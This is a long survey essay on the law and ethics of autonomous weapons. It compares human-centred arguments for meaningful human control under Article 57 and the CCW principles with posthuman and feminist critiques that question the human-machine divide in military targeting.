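# Critiques of the human-centred paradigm in autonomous weapons law: whether dividing human from machine hides how targeting works

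## Autonomous weapons, the law of targeting and the central place of the human

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether such weapons need their own rules. Most of that argument assumes a human-centred paradigm, in which a human being decides to use force and the machine is an object that the human must keep under control. A group of legal, feminist and science-studies scholars objects that people and machines already make targeting decisions together, so rules aimed at the line between them miss much of what happens in an attack. The dispute depends on a few definitions and on one article of a 1977 treaty.

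### What counts as an autonomous weapon

US forces are bound by the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which currently defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 version used the words "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change matters little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, uses almost the same wording. Its 2026 definition, quoted in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026), covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention".

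Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, and some weapons that meet them are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles and aircraft, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. It mostly operates where there are no civilians. Machine learning is expanding what autonomous weapons can target and where they can search, because it allows software to recognise objects in cluttered surroundings.

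Much depends on the verb "select", but nobody has settled what it covers. If an operator tells a weapon to find and destroy tanks of a certain model inside a valley, the operator has chosen a category and the weapon finds the particular tank. Under the American directive, the weapon selects the target, because the directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. On a broader reading, selection includes choosing the category, so the person and the machine share it. Sari argues that neither identification nor selection is a fully automated function, even in a truly autonomous weapon. His conclusion, drawn from military doctrine and diplomatic drafts rather than philosophy, is awkward for definitions based on the absence of the human.

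Remote piloting is a separate matter, since it concerns where the operator sits. The Department of Defense calls a platform remotely operated when someone who is not on board actively controls it. That person may make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains. But the same kind of aircraft can also be an autonomous weapon. Loitering munitions are drones that carry a warhead and circle until a target appears. They usually strike with human approval, but Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukrainian forces use some that apply force without it in the final stage of an attack. The American directive classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than as an AWS, if the operator picked the individual vehicle and the software only homed in on it, but public information does not always establish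 whether this was the case.

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data, predicts or recommends. It may recommend targets, but a person formally decides, and the system itself applies no force. Bode lists descriptive uses (combining data from many sensors), predictive ones (finding patterns and estimating what will happen) and prescriptive ones (advising a course of action). For Sari, the difference between an AWS and a decision-support system has legal consequences, because an AWS is a weapon and therefore subject to the law on weapons, whereas a decision-support system informs a decision that someone else carries out. American policy draws the same line, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers a ship's gun that shoots at missiles but can exclude headquarters software that ranks human targets.

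That boundary may move. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives and people who are fighting, never on civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians before and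 during the attack.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, explicitly places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. Sari notes that the duty to verify is also customary law. It therefore binds states that never ratified the Protocol, including the United States.

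A commander planning a strike might learn that a lorry full of artillery shells has stopped beside a block of flats. The lorry is a military objective and the flats are not, so she may aim only at the lorry. But she has to find out whether it holds shells, and a six-hour-old report is a poor basis for an attack if a drone could check again in ten minutes. She also has to consider whether a smaller warhead would do, or whether she could wait until the driver moves on. Then she estimates how many residents the explosion may kill and weighs this against how much losing the shells would weaken the enemy's artillery. The law gives no formula for this comparison. If she learns, even at the last moment, that the lorry is carrying flour, she must cancel the strike.

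If the commander uses an AWS for the same job, she launches a loitering munition with instructions to destroy military lorries of that type within a ten-kilometre square during the next six hours. She does not know which lorry it will hit or what will be standing next to it. As Sari reads the ICRC's position, the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. Sari replies that the commander cannot do so, because the duty to verify concerns the actual object under attack and lasts until that object is identified. She cannot assess proportionality before then either, because nobody can weigh the harm of hitting a military objective before establishing that there is one.

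Or suppose that no autonomous weapon is involved. Software at headquarters combines drone video, telephone data and old strike reports, marks the lorry as a probable ammunition carrier and puts it on a list. An officer reads the entry and approves it, and a pilot fires. On paper, this is the same as the commander's original strike. People planned it and a person decided on it, so there are people to whom Article 57's duties apply. Scholars who criticise the human-centred paradigm think this account leaves out most of the decision.

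### Loops and "meaningful human control"

Specialists usually sort these cases by the human's position in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can find and fire at targets while a person supervises and may veto an attack, though Bode notes that the time for a veto is sometimes limited. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack after activation.

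*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon's directive calls operator-supervised weapons. Under the directive, a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can veto the engagement. Bode uses the term "autonomous" only for systems where the human is out of the loop. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a ship's gun and still disagree about whether it is an AWS.

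Officials still think in these terms. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

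The term "in the loop" describes a person's place in the process, but not how much that person understands or can change. An operator who presses "approve" every few seconds with only a coordinate to go on is in the loop. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation named after the Protocol's article on the review of new weapons, wanted a standard that such an operator would fail, and in 2013 it began to call for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, writing for the organisation in 2016, made the phrase more specific. They said that the technology should be predictable and reliable, the user should have accurate information about the technology and the setting, there should be time to judge and intervene, and someone should be accountable.

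The phrase spread well beyond those who coined it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and on those that target people. The United States has kept its own formula, first set out in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no fixed minimum. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before fielding, and exempts some defensive systems from that review. Just Security complains that writers use "meaningful human control", "appropriate human judgment" and similar phrases interchangeably, although some concern technical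 capacity and others policy. The phrases share the assumption that the person is separate from the weapon and that an inspector could gauge how much control or judgement that person has.

### The 2019 guiding principles

Diplomats have done most of their work on autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a Group of Governmental Experts handles autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block what the rest support. Anews reports that the review conference of November 2026 again put off the question of binding rules and gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028.

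In 2019, states agreed by consensus on eleven guiding principles, which set out the human-centred paradigm in its official form. Under these principles, human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure accountability, including by operating these weapons systems "within a responsible chain of human command and control", and should not anthropomorphise the technology when they draft policy.

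In the sentence about accountability, humans hold accountability and cannot transfer it to machines. The chain of command consists of people, who command the weapon at the end of it. Under the warning against anthropomorphism, it would be a mistake for a delegate even to write that a weapon "decided" to fire.

The word "since" is odd, though. If accountability cannot pass to machines, humans hardly need to be told to keep it. The instruction makes sense only if accountability might disappear, because a machine's behaviour could cause harm for which no person can fairly be held accountable. Scholars call this a responsibility gap, and the drafters seem to have feared one even as they ruled out a transfer to machines.

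Another of the principles fits the scheme less well. Under it, "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with international law. The diplomats thus accepted that people shape a weapon long before anyone fires it. But they still treated human and machine as distinct from the start, with their interaction serving the human's purposes.

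### Three claims that the debate runs together

Someone who defends the central place of the human may be making any of three claims. The descriptive claim is that human and machine contributions to a targeting decision are separate and that an observer can tell them apart. Critics call this assumption the human-machine binary, and its truth depends on how headquarters and weapons work. The legal claim is that the duties of IHL fall on humans, which can be tested against treaties and state practice. The evaluative claim is that humans ought to decide whom to attack, regardless of what the law requires or who decides now.

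These are easy to confuse. The Pentagon official's statement that a human is always in the loop is, on its face, a description. Many readers will also infer that someone is legally answerable and that the arrangement is as it should be. If the human in fact contributed very little, the description would mislead, but the law would still apply to the same people and the moral demand would be no more or less justified.

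An army lawyer reviews the strike on the lorry that the software marked and asks who decided on it. The officer approved the entry, but he would never have looked at that street without the list. The list depended on thresholds engineers had set and labels analysts had attached to earlier images. The officer's own sense of what a suspicious lorry looks like had formed over months of work with the same software. The lawyer concludes that nobody can divide this decision into a human part and a machine part, so she rejects the descriptive claim.

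She can still write that the officer and his commander owed the duty to verify. Article 57 places that duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, however they came by their beliefs. Commanders have always relied on maps, informants and staff whose influence on them they could not fully trace. She can also hold that a person ought to make such decisions, and recommend slower approvals and access to the original video. Her reading of the facts gives her a reason to press for this, since human judgement needs more protection when software shapes it so easily. Bode's own position is close to this. She argues that one cannot understand agency in such settings by considering humans and machines separately, and she leads a research project on sustaining and strengthening human agency in military decisions.

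Conversely, someone may think that human and machine decisions are perfectly separable and conclude that the machine should decide because they find its decisions more accurate.

The claims are logically independent, but the facts still limit what the other two can achieve. If officers who work with targeting software could no longer check its proposals at all, Article 57 would still apply to them, but its duty to do "everything feasible" would require very little, and the demand that a human decide could not be met under that working arrangement.

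## The case for keeping the human at the centre

Most defenders of human control argue from what the law requires or from moral objections to a certain way of killing people. Few rely on the claim that an observer can neatly separate the person's contribution to a decision from the machine's, and some agree with the critics about how targeting works. Because their arguments have different premises, an objection that defeats one may not apply to another.

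### Duties that nobody can hand to a device

The legal argument starts from Article 57, whose duties fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. A device cannot owe or breach a duty, and the ICRC concludes that the people who owe these duties cannot pass them to a machine. Maya Brehm reaches the same conclusion in a 2019 policy note for the organisation Article 36. She adds that IHL focuses on the reasons of military commanders rather than those of sensor technicians or program designers. So it is not enough that someone made a relevant choice at some point.

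Kendall (2019), in *Law's Ends*, gives a more philosophical version of the argument, building on the work of the legal scholar Gregor Noll. Law, she writes, addresses subjects who can understand it, respond to it and answer for their response, whereas code addresses nobody and only makes something happen. On this view, just as a lift does not obey its weight limit when the motor cuts out, a weapon with the proportionality rule in its software does not obey that rule.

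But "cannot pass them on" has two meanings. The first is that the duty stays with the commander whatever equipment she uses, as it would if she relied on a bad map. Almost nobody denies this. It requires only that the duty be addressed to a human, so it would allow her to launch a loitering munition at a ten-kilometre square as long as she remained answerable for the result.

Or it may mean, as Brehm argues, that the commander must do the evaluating herself. In Brehm's view, those who decide on an attack must keep exercising discretion, including the discretion to spare someone who fits the description of a lawful target, and may not bind that discretion in advance through an algorithm. This does require a line between people and machines, but a rough one is enough if it separates using software to inform an evaluation from using software to replace one.

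It is doubtful that existing law contains the more demanding version. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) want a legal requirement of human control, but they assume for the sake of argument that machines could respect distinction, proportionality and precautions without a person's direct involvement. On that assumption, they find it difficult to say that current IHL prohibits such weapons. Since they favour the requirement and still struggle to find it in the targeting rules, the wording of Article 57 probably does not include it.

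### Killing by profile

*Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020) describes the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that uses thermal imaging to detect and track vehicles or people up to three kilometres away. It had a fully automated mode, but when Kalpouzos wrote, its users in the Korean Demilitarized Zone kept a person in the loop. Suppose someone switches the turret to automatic and a man walks into range. The sensors register his heat and outline, the software compares them with a stored profile, and the gun fires.

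Brehm objects to this even if the man is an enemy soldier whom the law allows the other side to kill, because nobody considered him. She argues that killing should happen for a reason, and that only someone who grasps what killing means can have one. Survivors and courts also need an intelligible account of why he was the target, which present algorithms often cannot supply. Peter Asaro, an early advocate of a ban, made a related argument about institutions in 2012. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he argued that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, and that justice "cannot be delegated to automated processes". On this view, using a formula that always picked the right people would still not be justice. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, who said that a person facing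 a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

Article 36 therefore wants a prohibition on using autonomous weapons against people, and rules for using them against objects. Brehm points out that states have drawn this kind of line before, for instance when they banned blinding lasers and treated anti-personnel mines differently from other mines. She also addresses the proposal to clear civilians from an area, control access and use the weapon only inside it. IHL presumes that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, but she warns that people inside such a zone would in effect have to show that they were not targets. This is a better argument than the general charge of dehumanisation, because a lawyer can check it against an existing rule.

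The dignity argument is less clear about what the wrong is. Brehm's example is the "signature strike", a drone attack on men whose identities are unknown but who show characteristics that analysts associate with terrorism. By her account, people intervened before and during every use of force in these strikes. If the wrong is matching a human being to a profile, an officer's approval does not remove it, and the objection applies equally to software that proposes targets. If the wrong is that nobody considered the victim, the argument needs a standard for how much consideration is enough.

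Shany and Shereshevsky write that dignity arguments assume a clear distinction between killing with and without meaningful human control. But a soldier may fire at coordinates sent by a distant command centre that itself relies on AI, and it is hard to say what morally separates his decision from that of the people who programmed and deployed an autonomous weapon. A rough distinction is enough to condemn a turret on automatic, but defenders of the dignity argument have not drawn one precise enough for the cases in between.

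### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky think the missing difference is choice. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers, but he chose not to. The philosopher Michael Walzer later used this story and others like it to show that soldiers sometimes step outside the logic of war.

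Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon removes that possibility and could use the maximum permissible force against every legitimate target. They do not rest their case on compassion alone, since soldiers' emotions also produce cruelty. They think it matters that the outcome stays open, even if a man survives only because of someone's whim, so that neither he nor the soldier aiming at him has to regard his death as already settled.

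They concede that a weapon that dramatically outperformed people in reducing harm might outweigh their argument. They also concede that designers might build a weapon that sometimes holds its fire when the law would let it shoot, though they see few signs that states plan to. The second concession seriously weakens their case. A weapon could conceivably be told to ignore men without rifles, and it would save some of the people whom a merciful soldier saves. They answer that such mercy would itself be scripted, which is true, but that would matter much less to the man who was spared.

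To turn the moral argument into law, Shany and Shereshevsky look first to the Martens clause, which is more than a century old and invokes "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties have gaps. They admit that this is risky. In 2009, guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross on civilians who take part in fighting used general principles to derive a duty to choose the least harmful means, and key states and commentators largely rejected it. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that their own starting point, that international humanitarian law is permissive, is uncontested.

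The case for keeping the human at the centre finds more support in human rights law, where human dignity has a firmer place. The UN Human Rights Committee has commented that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. The usual objection is that the more specific body of law, international humanitarian law (IHL), prevails in battle. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that human rights law might count as the more specific body for a concern that nobody anticipated when states codified IHL. This proposed reading reverses the normal order in wartime, and states that reject a treaty on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept the same duty through human rights law.

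They define human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, which an inspector could often verify. They therefore see an important difference for dignity between autonomous weapons and decision-support software. But that distinction can be clear even when the freedom to refuse that it protects has become empty. Orwell held his fire in Spain partly because he saw that the enemy soldier was holding up his trousers as he ran. An officer who receives a coordinate and a confidence score is just as free to refuse, but sees nothing that might prompt him to do so.

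### How systems wear down restraint

Supporters of autonomous weapons often point to the rage, fear and revenge of human soldiers. Renic and Schwarz answer that some of the worst violence in history was dispassionate. They examine the British drives against guerrillas and civilians in the Boer War, the Nazi camps, the American war in Vietnam and the later American drone programme. They trace "intensified systematization" through these cases, a process in which calculation, classification and optimisation come to dominate killing. They state explicitly that they are not treating autonomous weapons as morally equivalent to genocide.

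The argument draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken ordinary moral inhibitions. Authorisation shifts the decision to a higher authority, so the subordinate no longer feels that it is his. Routinisation breaks the work into procedures, which leaves fewer occasions for doubt and focuses attention on doing each task well. Dehumanisation deprives the victim of moral standing and, in time, the perpetrator of agency.

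In Vietnam, the United States measured success by the body count, and American forces came to regard almost anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a potential enemy. The United States at first claimed that its drone programme targeted confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but standards fell as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

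Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three processes. Operators rarely understand the computation fully, so they tend to defer to it, which gives the machine the authority that a superior officer once had. Different people design the system, set its parameters and supervise it, and perhaps none of them sees the whole process. The target appears as a statistical classification. Kevin Jon Heller replies that such weapons merely execute rules that people programmed, which Renic and Schwarz consider true but incomplete.

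The history supports their claim about systems better than their claim about autonomy. People staffed every stage of every episode they describe, so these episodes are not evidence that removing the operator makes things worse. That claim rests on a separate premise that human soldiers are capable of restraint, even though they often fail to show it, and machines are not.

Of all the arguments for keeping the human at the centre, Renic and Schwarz's depends least on a clear division between human and machine. They write that people will remain intrinsic to autonomous weapons systems, and that the issue is which kind of humanity the technology encourages. Their argument would hold even if human and machine agency were proved inseparable. But it applies almost as well to a headquarters full of analysts working through a software-generated list, so it cannot justify special rules for autonomous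 weapons alone.

### Judgement and calculation

Kalpouzos thinks lawyers have contributed to the problem by encouraging what he calls "double elevation", the promise that military technology will raise its users above their enemies, through distance and invulnerability, and above themselves, by replacing fallible judgement with calculation. American forces pursued this ambition in Operation Igloo White, hiding sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat, engine noise and the smell of urine. The readings appeared on terminals in Thailand and helped direct aircraft to targets. The operation failed, but the ambition persisted. Lawyers serve it, he argues, when they ask only whether some future machine could meet the rule on proportionality, treating the rule as an engineering specification.

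Kalpouzos argues against this by drawing on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began attacking artificial intelligence research in the 1960s. Dreyfus held that understanding depends on having a body, needs and a cultural background, which no set of symbols can reproduce. Kalpouzos applies this to law. He considers someone deciding whether the deaths of residents beside an ammunition lorry would be excessive. That person has to weigh things that have no common unit, in one particular place, and take responsibility for the result.

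Kalpouzos also claims that AI has so far failed at anything beyond mechanical tasks and can never succeed. That claim has become harder to defend, and his argument is better without it. Even if a machine produced proportionality assessments that experienced commanders could not tell from their own, he could still say that people who kill on behalf of a community must take responsibility for the rules by which they do it. This is a claim about values, so no test of the machine's abilities would refute it.

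Kendall agrees that judgement cannot be removed, because there is no rule for applying rules. She adds that military software works in intervals too short for human perception, so a faster system leaves less room for judgement however many supervisors it has. But she also criticises the law itself, noting that modern IHL took shape in the late colonial period to restrain wars between European powers, and that its protection of "civilians" largely excluded colonised people. In an exercise she cites, described by the writer Eyal Weizman, people appear to have turned judgement into arithmetic without an algorithm. Israeli experts on law and military ethics each wrote down how many civilian deaths they would accept as proportionate, and the average of their answers was 3.14.

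Kendall puts more hope in refusal than in regulation. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to identify objects in drone video. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. She acknowledges that other contractors took up the work.

Kalpouzos and Kendall's positions depend on a distinction between judging and calculating, and people can do either. Kalpouzos says that humans and machines are merging in their understanding of the rules, which he calls "merged heteronomy". He warns that a person in the loop is no guarantee, because the loop itself is changing. He doubts that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would succeed, and thinks that it might not address the real problem even if it did. He therefore accepts much of what the critics say about how targeting works but still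 wants human judgement at the centre, so refuting the human-machine binary would not refute his position.

### The rule that humans make all moral decisions

Designers need something more definite than situated judgement. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) propose a strict rule that only humans make moral decisions. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy and freedom as well as life and physical safety. People must have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to decide, or they become scapegoats for bad design. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people made earlier, but they may not act autonomously in any way that influences a moral decision's outcome.

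This version does need a sharp boundary, and Van Diggelen and colleagues try it on three naval examples. A guided torpedo that hits its target only carries out a decision that people made before it left the ship. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature. An unmanned vessel neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat. They concede that these examples lie on a spectrum and that the boundary "is not clearly definable". Experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

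The concession does not by itself defeat the argument. A traffic law can fix a time for switching on headlights even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night. The torpedo and the unmanned vessel still differ clearly, and states could agree on how to classify the mine. But this is a weaker position than the original claim, which used the words "all" and "none". If compliance depends on expert judgement, a manufacturer's expert may conclude that a mine carries out an order while a campaigner's expert concludes that the same mine makes a decision.

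The ban on influencing outcomes has a more serious problem. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves note that software that automatically sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead people further down the chain to use force. Taken literally, the rule forbids that software, along with most decision support. If the rule is read loosely enough to permit the software, the resulting attack counts as a human decision, even though the label "hostile" may have already determined it.

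The argument for enabling people still holds, because it doesn't depend on dividing human from machine. An inspector can find out whether an officer had twenty seconds or twenty minutes, and whether he saw the original video, without deciding where the human ends and the machine begins. The argument for limiting machines also holds, as a matter of degree. The more loosely a person describes the target, the more the machine has to determine, so limits on the type of target, the area and the duration all reduce what is left to the machine.

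Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control. A commander planning a strike the day before can think carefully but doesn't know what will be near the target, while an operator watching on a screen can see what is there but may have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust at the last minute. They also say that military command has no single moral decision-maker, and that control emerges from interactions between several people and machines over time. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that assigns each moral decision to one kind of agent.

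## The posthuman and feminist critique of the human-machine divide

Kalpouzos thinks that people and machines are merging in the way they understand rules, yet he still wants human judgement at the centre. Posthuman theorists doubt that a self-contained human ever existed. A small group of feminist international lawyers has brought this doubt into the debate on autonomous weapons. Most of them use it to argue that a ban would miss much of what already happens, and two of them propose that the law protect "war-machines" as well as people.

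### Agency between things

Posthuman theory denies that the human is a separate, self-contained subject ranked above other things. Posthuman theorists think that the independent, rational individual never existed, because people have always depended on tools, other species and one another. The theory is easy to confuse with transhumanism, but transhumanists want to perfect that individual by using technology to escape human biological limits.

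Arvidsson (2024) writes in *Posthuman Feminism as a Theoretical and Methodological Approach to International Law* that posthuman feminism aims both to dismantle hierarchies among people, such as those of race, gender and class, and to end the supremacy of people over everything else. Much of the first aim comes from feminists, who had long objected that the supposedly universal human being of law and philosophy closely resembled a white, Western, heterosexual man.

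Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher who trained as a physicist, argues in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007) that agency does not belong to separate things. Barad begins with an experiment in which light passes through two narrow slits and produces the bands that waves produce. If the experimenter changes the equipment to record which slit the light passes through, the bands disappear and the light behaves like particles. Following the physicist Niels Bohr, Barad concludes that "wave" and "particle" describe the light and the equipment together, not the light alone. Barad generalises from this that things get their boundaries and properties from the relations they are in, and that agency, the capacity to make a difference, lies in those relations. Barad calls this "intra-action", because "interaction" suggests things that exist separately before they meet.

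On Barad's view, nobody could isolate the decision of the officer who approved the strike on the lorry from the software's contribution, because working with the software has shaped even what counts as deciding for him. Barad also holds that practices create boundaries between things and that these boundaries are then real, so it doesn't follow that the officer and the program are alike or equally answerable.

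The physics is an analogy here. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret the experiment, and no interpretation could establish the part of the claim about how officers behave at a headquarters, which needs evidence about officers.

### What a ban on autonomous weapons would miss

Emily Jones applied these ideas to weapons law in *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). She objects that participants in the debate treat autonomous weapons as unlike any other invention that can kill, when people are handing killing over to a much wider range of technologies. She expanded the argument in her doctoral thesis, *Cyborgs, Gods and Post-Capitalist Futures* (2019), and returned to it in a book, *Feminist Theory and International Law* (2023).

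Jones argues that campaigners and officials on all sides of the debate picture the autonomous weapon as something other than human, whose autonomy people can limit from outside. She thinks film robots, which nearly always have a human shape, encourage people to look for an artificial person. This leads to a definition of autonomy so demanding that a ban might cover almost nothing. She would treat automation and autonomy as a continuum.

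This premise fitted the 2018 debate better than it fits the present one. The 2019 guiding principles already mention human-machine interaction, and researchers such as Bode and van Diggelen start from it. But the premise still holds for the American and Red Cross definitions, which depend on the absence of human intervention. It matters most there because definitions determine what a treaty covers.

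Her next premise is that people and machines already make life-and-death decisions together. She introduces it with an example from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. Someone once decided how many seconds a traffic light gives pedestrians to cross, and whether to assume they all walk equally fast. Those decisions are now built into the light, and people seldom ask about them until there is an accident.

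Jones's main military example is the signature strike on people who match a profile. According to the account she relies on, the United States struck known individuals a few times a year and carried out signature strikes a few times a week. The profile came from "pattern of life" analysis, which combined aerial surveillance, intercepted communications, phone taps and location data into a file on a person or a network. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou wrote that such a file, "once it becomes thick enough, will constitute a death warrant". People still read the file, judged it sufficient and operated the drone. But machines had gathered the material and estimated how likely the person was to be involved with a terrorist group, so Jones counts the decision as joint.

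Jones then turns to soldiers' bodies. The Boomerang system, which locates the source of gunfire, was first mounted on trucks and now has a wearable version, the Warrior-X. The soldier still has to use the information and fire. Exoskeletons make soldiers stronger and can return disabled soldiers to work. An American laboratory recorded the brain activity of six commercial and military pilots, then stimulated novices' brains through electrode caps while they trained in a flight simulator. The laboratory reported that the novices flew better. Jones suspects that the autonomous weapon of the future may be an upgraded human rather than a robot.

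Some of these examples support the premise better than others. The signature strike supports it best, because the software's output was part of the reason for killing a particular person. The gunfire locator also informs the choice of whom to shoot, although a soldier can also locate a shot by ear. An exoskeleton makes no decisions, and a pilot who learned faster with electrodes on his head still flies the aircraft himself. Jones uses these last cases to imagine soldiers whose upgrades suppress their emotions or settle in advance whom they treat as a target. That may happen, but it is a forecast. Her claim that people and machines *already* decide together rests mostly on surveillance and targeting software, and on air-defence systems such as the Patriot, which she adds in the book.

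If both premises hold, a ban on autonomous weapons would not address most of Jones's concerns. A signature strike would fall outside the ban because people take part in it. The soldier in the exoskeleton would also fall outside it, because people don't regard soldiers as weapons. Fleur Johns, a law professor in Sydney who reviewed the relevant chapter of the book for Völkerrechtsblog in 2023, argues that a government such as the British one can champion its commitment to a limit that supposedly no weapon has reached yet, while continuing to develop combinations of human and machine.

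The conclusion needs correcting because existing law already covers signature strikes and targeting software, although it has no rule written specifically for them. Article 57 binds an officer who orders such a strike just as it binds an artillery commander. A lawyer who thinks the general rules work well could accept every fact Jones cites and still see no gap in the law. Jones therefore also has to show that the general rules fail when software shapes what the officer believes.

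Jones wants to keep the campaigners' aim of bringing killing machines under law and extend it to all technologies, because a system that nobody built as a weapon can still kill. She borrows her method from xenofeminism, a movement that seeks to take over technology for feminist ends instead of rejecting it. She criticises the xenofeminist manifesto for leaving out militarism and adds an anti-militarist position of her own. That position is narrower than pacifism, since she opposes the industrial and technological military complex without condemning everyone who takes up arms against an oppressor.

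She finds a partial model in a European Parliament resolution on robotics from February 2017, which proposed licences for designers and users and avoided relying on a distinction between automation and autonomy. The draft licence barred users from turning a robot into a weapon, but the resolution contained nothing on robots built as weapons from the start.

*Posthuman Feminism's Diagnostics and Horizons for International Law* (Jiang, 2024) describes Jones's book as calling for more public oversight and for arms control to use ethical criteria that cover the relation between people and intelligent machines. Jones also looks outside international law, to feminist work on data and Indigenous guidelines for designing AI. She concedes that powerful military states are unlikely to give up control in this way without mass political pressure.

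### Whom "the human" leaves out

Demands for human control leave open which human is meant. Matilda Arvidsson addressed this question in a 2018 article on targeting, summarised by Jones, Kendall and Otomo (2018) in *Gender, War and Technology*. She read the transcripts of a 2010 drone attack that killed civilians in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Those involved combined digital identification of people on the ground with visual cues, and their judgements were gendered throughout. She argues that in IHL the human is imagined as either a male combatant or a female civilian.

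Arvidsson and Sjöstedt (2023) write in *Ordering Human–Other Relationships* that, in practice, armed forces largely equate lawful targets with "military age males", and that the law's model object of protection is a woman who behaves as people expect women to behave. They see a similar ranking among things. Livestock has more protection than wild animals, and a drinking-water installation has more than water, because livestock and installations are useful to people. In 2014 the Taliban released a video of a captured military dog, which they called an American prisoner of war, though it had worked with British forces. Its captors reportedly fed it chicken and kebab meat, although under IHL it had no claim to a prisoner's treatment and would have counted as a military target.

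The treaties don't define a combatant as a man. The presumption of civilian status protects men too, so an officer who treats every man of fighting age as a fighter breaks the law. Arvidsson's finding is therefore a criticism of practice more than of the rules, and a conventional lawyer could answer it by asking for better compliance. But it is still a problem for anyone who expects a person in the loop to protect the people on the ground. If the analyst who labels the images and the officer who approves the strike both see a man with a phone as a probable fighter, the officer's approval adds no further check. Jones makes a related point that analysts often read the files behind signature strikes in racialised and gendered ways, so some people's files are more likely than others' to lead to their deaths.

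Arvidsson calls the "human in the loop" an idealised figure. International lawyers often use such figures, she argues, and they have concrete effects even though they are fictions. She also asks why IHL should keep the categories of human and weapon if nobody can meaningfully distinguish them any longer. Not all feminist lawyers question these categories. In the 2025 handbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Kanetake works with the notion of meaningful human control and re-examines it through several strands of feminism, including liberal and critical race feminism.

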